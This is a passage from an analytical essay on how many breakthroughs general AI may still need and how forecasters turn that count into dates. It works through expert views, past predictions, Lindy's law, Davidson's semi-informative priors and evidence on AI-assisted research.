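| Altman, 2025 | None | Nothing he considers fundamental | The basis of general AI |
| Amodei, 2026 | None, or perhaps one | Possibly continual learning | The basis of general AI |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | One or two | Continual learning, memory, planning and other abilities | A key component |
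| Sutskever, 2025 | At least one | The ability to generalise as people do | Useful, but not enough |
| Byrnes, 2025 | One central algorithm | The learning method of the cortex | Little or none |
| Carmack, 2022 | Fewer than six | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chollet, 2025 | One or two | Search for programs, guided by a network | A source of intuition |
| LeCun, 2026 | A new design with several parts | World models | A minor part at most |
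| Marcus, since 2020 | About four | Symbols, knowledge, reasoning and models of situations | One component |

### Whether the numbers mean the same thing

Hassabis and Byrnes could both say that one breakthrough is missing, but they disagree about most of its implications. If Hassabis is right, the company with the best language model is close to building general AI, whereas on Byrnes's view that company might have to start again and a small, little-known group could overtake it.

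People also use the same words for different ideas. Hassabis and LeCun both think AI still needs world models, but they disagree about how to build them. Hassabis, who told Kantrowitz that world models are essential for long-term planning, regards DeepMind's video generator Veo as a step towards one because it has learned roughly how liquids and objects behave. Veo generates realistic video, the kind of detailed prediction that LeCun wants to avoid.

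Adding up the lists could count some ideas twice. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected arguments that current methods are inadequate, warns that the arguments may overlap, depending on how people understand them. Sutskever points to poor generalisation, Chollet to missing program search and Marcus to missing symbols, but these could be one weakness or three separate problems.

The number of breakthroughs still needed also depends on how general AI is defined. Altman told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that the term was "under-defined", and that he wished people could agree general AI had already passed. Hassabis rejected this and insisted that general AI must have every human cognitive ability, including Einstein's. Zero further breakthroughs could be the correct count by Altman's standard, and two by Hassabis's.

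### Earlier claims of a missing ingredient

Some confident claims have been wrong. In January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun's doubts still have some force when it comes to clearing a real table, which is much harder than answering questions about one.

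Marcus's record is more mixed. His March 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, used examples such as a system that labelled an apple an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper with that word on it. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and progress did not stop. But models still state falsehoods with confidence, as he expected. Many also solve problems by writing and running code, which is made of symbols, and Marcus considers this a vindication. This supports his view that symbols are useful, but the models learned to write code through ordinary training, without the built-in symbolic machinery he had in mind.

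Chollet said in 2024 that larger language models would not solve his first ARC test, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and suggested that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, much as his theory required. OpenAI's researchers described it as a language model with more reinforcement learning. If both descriptions are fair, Chollet was right that a system had to search, though it didn't need the separate search program he may have expected.

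The critics' predictions about pre-training held up better. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the company's largest model at the time and relied mainly on more pre-training. It scored 36.7% on a US mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost far less to run, scored 87.3%. More pre-training might eventually have closed the gap, but adding another method cost much less. Because that method was decades old, people who had said scaling wasn't enough and people who had said no new idea was needed could both claim to have been right.

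In most of these cases, the critics had found a real weakness but were wrong about what would fix it. Their record probably looks worse than it should, because a claim that an ingredient is missing is easier to refute than to confirm. A single system that does the supposedly impossible thing refutes the claim, while confirming it requires someone to find the ingredient and everyone to agree that it was a new idea rather than good engineering.

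### Interests and agreement

O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards people with a financial or political stake in a technology, and nearly everyone quoted here has such a stake. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that more compute will pay off. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google's "deep and rich research bench" is an advantage, and it would be if breakthroughs are necessary. Sutskever has much less money for computing than OpenAI does, so he would benefit from a return to research. Chollet has a company working on program search, LeCun has one working on world models, and Marcus has built much of his public career on criticising deep learning. Many AAAI members have spent decades on methods other than neural networks.

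Given these interests, it is unsurprising that most of these researchers think the missing idea is the one they are working on. This doesn't prove that anyone is insincere, because people choose their work partly based on what they already believe. Kahn reports, for example, that LeCun's disagreement with Meta over language models contributed to his decision to leave. Altman's 2023 remark that language models would not be enough carries more weight than most because it went against his interest in selling them.

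The AAAI panel, Hassabis, Byrnes and Andrej Karpathy disagree about language models in other ways, but all say that current systems lack continual learning. Their agreement is useful evidence, though not four independent discoveries, because they read one another's work. They also differ on how to provide this ability. Hassabis hopes to add it to existing models, while Byrnes thinks it requires a different kind of learning algorithm. Amodei suspects that general AI can largely do without it.

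## From a number of ideas to a date

Hassabis thinks general AI needs one or two more breakthroughs, Marcus about four, and Nielsen "many, many" deep ideas. To turn any of these counts into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how often researchers find such ideas and how long they would take to build a working system after finding the last one. Nielsen concluded that deep learning was "several decades (at least)" from general AI, but gave no figure for the number of ideas, the rate of finding them or the building time.

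### Nielsen's forecast after eleven years

Nobody can yet say whether Nielsen's forecast is right. "Several decades" most naturally means 30 years or more, so general AI would have to arrive before 2045 to prove the forecast wrong, or before 2035 if 20 years is enough to count.

Events since 2015 count against it to some extent. Systems now write programs, solve research-level mathematics problems and learn unfamiliar games as they play, and Scott Alexander's list of landmarks has only three new entries for those years. Anyone who believed in 2015 that getting from recognising digits to these abilities would take dozens of deep ideas was wrong. But Nielsen made no forecast about these abilities, and a field can advance quickly for a decade and then get stuck on a problem such as continual learning.

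He also attached no probability to his forecast, so if general AI arrived early, we couldn't tell how wrong he had been. He repeated the joke that when a scientist says a discovery is ten or more years away, the scientist means "I've got no idea".

People still make the same inference. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general AI needs fundamental discoveries that "could easily take many decades", and that nothing suggests they are close. The lack of signs is weak evidence that they are far off, because deep ideas seldom come with warning. In 2016, few people could have given a good reason to expect the transformer within a year.

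### A worked example

The following calculation is only an illustration. Between 2010 and 2024, Alexander's list has gaps of seven, five and two years, an average of 4.7. Suppose that ideas of this size arrive at random at that average rate, and that general AI arrives with the last one. If k ideas are missing, the chance of waiting more than x years is the chance that fewer than k ideas arrive in that time:

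`P(wait > x) = e^(−x/4.7) · [1 + x/4.7 + … + (x/4.7)^(k−1) / (k−1)!]`

For a single idea, only the 1 remains in the square brackets, and the chance falls to one half after a little over three years.

| Ideas missing | Median wait | Range with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 6 months to 11 years |
| 2 | 8 years | 2.5 to 18 years |
| 10 | 45 years | 29 to 66 years |
| 100 | 465 years | 408 to 527 years |

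At this rate, 30 years is enough for only about seven deep ideas, which is fewer than "many, many" suggests. Either Nielsen expected deep ideas to come more often, or he meant "at least" to allow for much longer than 30 years.

The ranges in the table are too narrow because they treat the rate as known. It is estimated from only three gaps, and a true average gap anywhere from 2.6 to 12.7 years would fit them reasonably well. The median wait for ten missing ideas could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 123 years. The estimate depends just as much on the starting point. Starting in 1967, with the multi-layer perceptron, adds the 43 years before modern deep learning and raises the average gap to 14 years. Ten ideas would then take about 138 years.

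The level of detail matters less, provided the forecaster keeps it the same throughout. Suppose a historian splits each landmark since 2010 into five smaller ideas, so that a smaller idea arrives every 11 months. Ten missing landmarks then become fifty missing smaller ideas, and the median wait is 46 years, almost the same as before. But if the forecaster combines the count of landmarks with the rate for smaller ideas, the wait falls to nine years, and the opposite error raises it to 232. A forecaster can easily make this mistake by taking the count from an expert and the rate from a historian's list.

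### The Median Group's model

The Median Group's model avoids the problem by using a share instead of a number. The user guesses the share of insights needed for general AI that researchers have already found, and the group dated the insights on its own long list. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasts, the group fitted a straight line to the growth since 1945 in the number of discoveries it judged at least as significant as long short-term memory networks.

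A simplified version shows how this produces a date. Suppose the line starts from zero in 1945, so the field had made 73 years of steady progress by 2018, when the group made its list. If those years produced half of the necessary insights, the other half will take 73 more. If they produced 90%, the rest will take eight years, and if they produced only 10%, the rest will take 657. The number of entries on the list cancels out, so how finely the group divided the insights doesn't matter. But the share already found is just as hard to know as the number still missing.

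A user who doesn't want to guess the share can use a Pareto distribution, a curve that allows for very large totals:

`P(total > m) = (n / m)^α`

Here n is the number of insights found so far, m is any larger number, and α sets how quickly the probability falls. If α is 1, the total has an even chance of being at most twice the number already found. A smaller α makes very large totals more likely.

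Epoch AI reports that the model gives general AI a 4% chance of arriving by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median later than the year 3000. In the simplified version, an α of about 0.22 roughly reproduces these figures. That value implies a more than one in three chance that researchers have found less than 1% of what they need. The very late median therefore comes mostly from the shape of the curve, and the history of AI provides little evidence for that shape. Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each one, and gave this model 3% of the weight.

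### Lindy's law

Alexander's own forecast in Astral Codex Ten (May 2026) needs no list, only the date of the last advance of the right size. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If t years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of waiting more than x further years for the next is

`P(wait > x) = t / (t + x)`

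The formula follows if today is equally likely to be any point in the gap between one advance and the next. The transformer is nine years old. The wait for an equally large advance will exceed three years only if the whole gap is longer than 12 years, which would put today in the first three quarters of it. The chance of that is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor within three years. The median wait is nine years, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance of waiting less than about five.

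Alexander is answering people who say that general AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. By his reasoning, they should allow a 25% chance that the paradigm arrives in the next three to five years. People who think language models are enough expect general AI in about the same time.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that one missing idea guarantees a long wait, but the figures depend on which advance you count from. The median wait is nine years only if learning from human feedback and long chains of reasoning were smaller advances than the transformer. If reasoning models count as an equal advance, the count starts in 2024 and the median is two years. Applying the same law to general AI itself would give a median of another 70 years, or 2096, because researchers have pursued it for 70 years, since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956.

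The law can also fail badly after a long quiet period. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have implied only about a 2% chance of another landmark within a year, yet Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010.

Alexander applies Lindy's law to only one missing advance, but it can be extended to several. The same formula follows from assuming at first that every steady rate of discovery is equally likely, then updating on t years without a success. This method gives a median wait of 22 years for two transformer-sized advances and 125 years for ten. These waits are much longer than the eight and 45 years in the worked example because nine years without a successor suggest a slower rate.

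### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to general AI as a whole in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defined general AI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much work had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built general AI. He asked what chance that person should give to its being built by 2036.

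Davidson begins with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year of research is a trial, and after n failures in a row the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, this gives a 20% chance of general AI by 2036. Lindy's law gives the same answer, since it puts the chance of no success by then at 64/(64 + 16), or 80%.

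He rejects that answer because Laplace's rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. He prefers a starting chance of about one in 300, based on how often ambitious technologies succeed once a serious field of researchers sets out to build them, and on how rarely a technology transforms work and society. This has the same effect as adding 299 imaginary failed years to Lindy's formula, and the chance of success by 2036 falls to 4%. It rises to 8% if he counts trials by researchers' time instead of calendar years, and to 15% if he counts them by compute, because both were growing fast and would add many more trials by 2036. His combined estimate is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

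Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must reach several goals in sequence, which is close to Nielsen's picture of many missing ideas. This version greatly lowers the chance of success in the field's early decades but hardly changes the figure for 2036, because it does not assume how many goals had been completed by 2020. He found that an estimate below about 5% depends mainly on having expected, before any research began, that general AI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures since 1956 are by themselves too few to justify such a low figure.

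This estimate is meant as a starting point. The person in isolation has never heard of language models, and someone who has should change the estimate, but the method can't be used to calculate by how much.

### Parallel work, harder problems and time to scale

Each of these calculations simplifies how research works, and some of the simplifications greatly affect the result. The worked example assumes that the field as a whole finds ideas one after another. If different groups instead looked for all the missing ideas at once, and each idea took 4.7 years on average, the median wait for the last of ten would be 13 years instead of 45. For the last of a hundred, it would be 23 years instead of 465.

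This calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that every idea gets as much effort as the whole field spent on one. Some ideas also depend on earlier ones, as reinforcement learning on hard problems depended on pre-training. But the calculation shows that even a hundred missing ideas need not take centuries to find, if people can work on them separately.

Growth in the number of researchers could also shorten the wait. Submissions to the NeurIPS conference rose nearly 12-fold between 2015 and 2025. If the rate of deep ideas rose at the same pace from now on, ten ideas would take about ten years. But there is no sign that landmarks already arrive 12 times as often as in 2015. Alexander thinks that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the growing difficulty of discoveries, which keeps the gaps between them roughly constant. He expects the gaps to shrink in AI research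 because its workforce has grown so quickly and AI systems are starting to contribute.

Discoveries get harder faster on some problems than on others. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects long records of progress on several problems. One record tracks the best proven limit on how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. The exponent in that limit fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. By contrast, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on average since 2013, on fixed hardware. Nobody knows which of these the search for general AI resembles.

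Forecasters can easily overlook this effect. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* using a model that implicitly assumed software improvements would not get harder to find. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected this and also lowered the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. Together these changes delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman programmer by about two years.

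A new idea also has to be scaled up before it is useful. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT. Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time building larger systems, and that a company could now try a new idea at full size quickly because the data centres already exist. This seems right for an idea that runs well on today's chips and learns from data that companies already have. A method that required robots to learn from years of physical experience would benefit much less from existing data centres. A five-year delay matters most when few ideas are missing. It would raise the median wait from three years to eight if one idea is missing, but only from 45 to 50 if ten are.

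Alexander goes further and suggests that missing ideas may cause no noticeable delay. He expects that when companies reach the limits of scaling, they will find a replacement among their existing proposals within a few months, and progress will continue at the old rate. This is hard to reconcile with a median wait of nine years, unless companies already have a good proposal. Alexander partly avoids the conflict by calling Lindy's law an upper bound, but his estimate of a few months is still a guess about ideas nobody has tested at scale.

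### Can AI supply the missing ideas?

If AI systems can find new ideas themselves, past rates of discovery are a poor guide to future ones. METR looked for signs of this in public records and found large differences between fields. Discoveries of security flaws have risen sharply. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the number rose from six to 39 by early August, and AI systems found at least 18 of them.

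In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, though METR warns that papers are not the same as discoveries. METR checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped resolve two problems and half of another in 2026. It considers this weak evidence of faster progress, since such lists are short and their problems are rarely solved.

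METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series of records for better algorithms, the records closest to what general AI may need. In the nanoGPT speed contest, AI systems had made five attributed contributions, which accounted for a small share of the progress. In a similar contest to train a network that recognises small photographs, an AI system set the latest accepted record by cutting the time by about 23%, a typical improvement for that contest. METR found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple system improved on the best known result for all five optimisation problems they tried.

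METR suggests that the differences may arise because companies have spent far more on finding security flaws, because the problems suit language models better, or because AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. Published examples from inside the companies are modest. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. It would take 69 successive savings of that size to halve the training time.

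Even a sharp rise in these records would not resolve the main uncertainty. Security flaws, proofs and faster programs are quick to test, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. A deep idea has no quick test, and may look mediocre in a small experiment, as the transformer sometimes did.

Open-ended research is a closer test, and the results are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both sets of results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and companies have since released stronger models, but the results suggest that carrying out experiments was easier for the agents than deciding what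 would count as a worthwhile finding.

The laboratories report faster change. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a piece of work can be led without a new idea. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

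The AI Futures Project tries to turn this into a forecast by separating coding from research taste (skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them). Automated coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but it still has limited compute for them. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. The outcome then depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find.

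In the group's central case, each doubling of research speed after full automation would take 20% longer than the one before, without help from better coding or more compute. But in 38% of its simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first took a year and each later one took 70% as long as the one before, research speed would keep doubling until it reached some other limit, and all the doublings would fit within three and a half years. A long list of missing ideas would then cause little delay. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on this question than on its dates, and the group admits that some of the model's settings are intuitive guesses.

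### What current forecasts assume

| Forecast in 2026 | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
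| Metaculus, first general AI | One system that passes a harder set, including a physical task | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff | Mid-2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute published its figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). A "strong professional" means someone better than 90% of the people in the occupation. The superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting other events. The experts' median chance of general AI before 2100 was only 80%, so their date of 2050 implies roughly a 40% chance by then, rather than 50%.

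Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, sets much more specific conditions. Its weaker version of general AI has to hold a convincing text conversation, interpret ambiguous sentences like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger version has to hold a longer and tougher conversation, answer expert exam questions, write code and assemble a model car. Neither tests continual learning directly. According to Epoch AI, the median Metaculus prediction for general AI was 2039 in October 2022, so the expected date has become about seven years earlier in under four years.

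The definition of general AI can change a forecast more than the number of missing ideas does. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. That 69-year gap is larger than the gap between one missing idea and ten in the worked example.

Neither the Forecasting Research Institute nor Metaculus requires its forecasters to assume a particular number of ideas. At the rate in the worked example, there would be time for five or six more landmarks by 2050 and one or two by October 2032. These counts don't show what the forecasters believe, but they differ by about as much as Carmack's and Hassabis's guesses. In its review, Epoch AI noticed a similar pattern among models. Those that extrapolated from known inputs such as compute gave earlier dates,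 while those based on historical rates gave far later ones, probably because they left room for several unforeseen breakthroughs.

The AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete. Its forecast accounts for new ideas indirectly, because earlier ideas helped produce the trend. The group assumes that the trend will continue for at least a few years, and it too cites Lindy's law as a guide to how long trends last. In an early 2026 update, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder would fall well short of general AI, but his colleague Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years.

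Kokotajlo accepts that AI may lack two important abilities, continual learning and learning from little data. He wrote in December 2025 that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI had so far come only a small part of the way to human level in both. He still gives early dates for general AI because he thinks AI may be able to automate most AI research without either ability. Companies could instead update a model's weights regularly, give it large stores of files, and let it learn from all its deployed copies at once. He expects the automated researchers to find the missing ideas soon afterwards. On this view, a missing idea delays general AI by many years only if AI research can't be automated without it.
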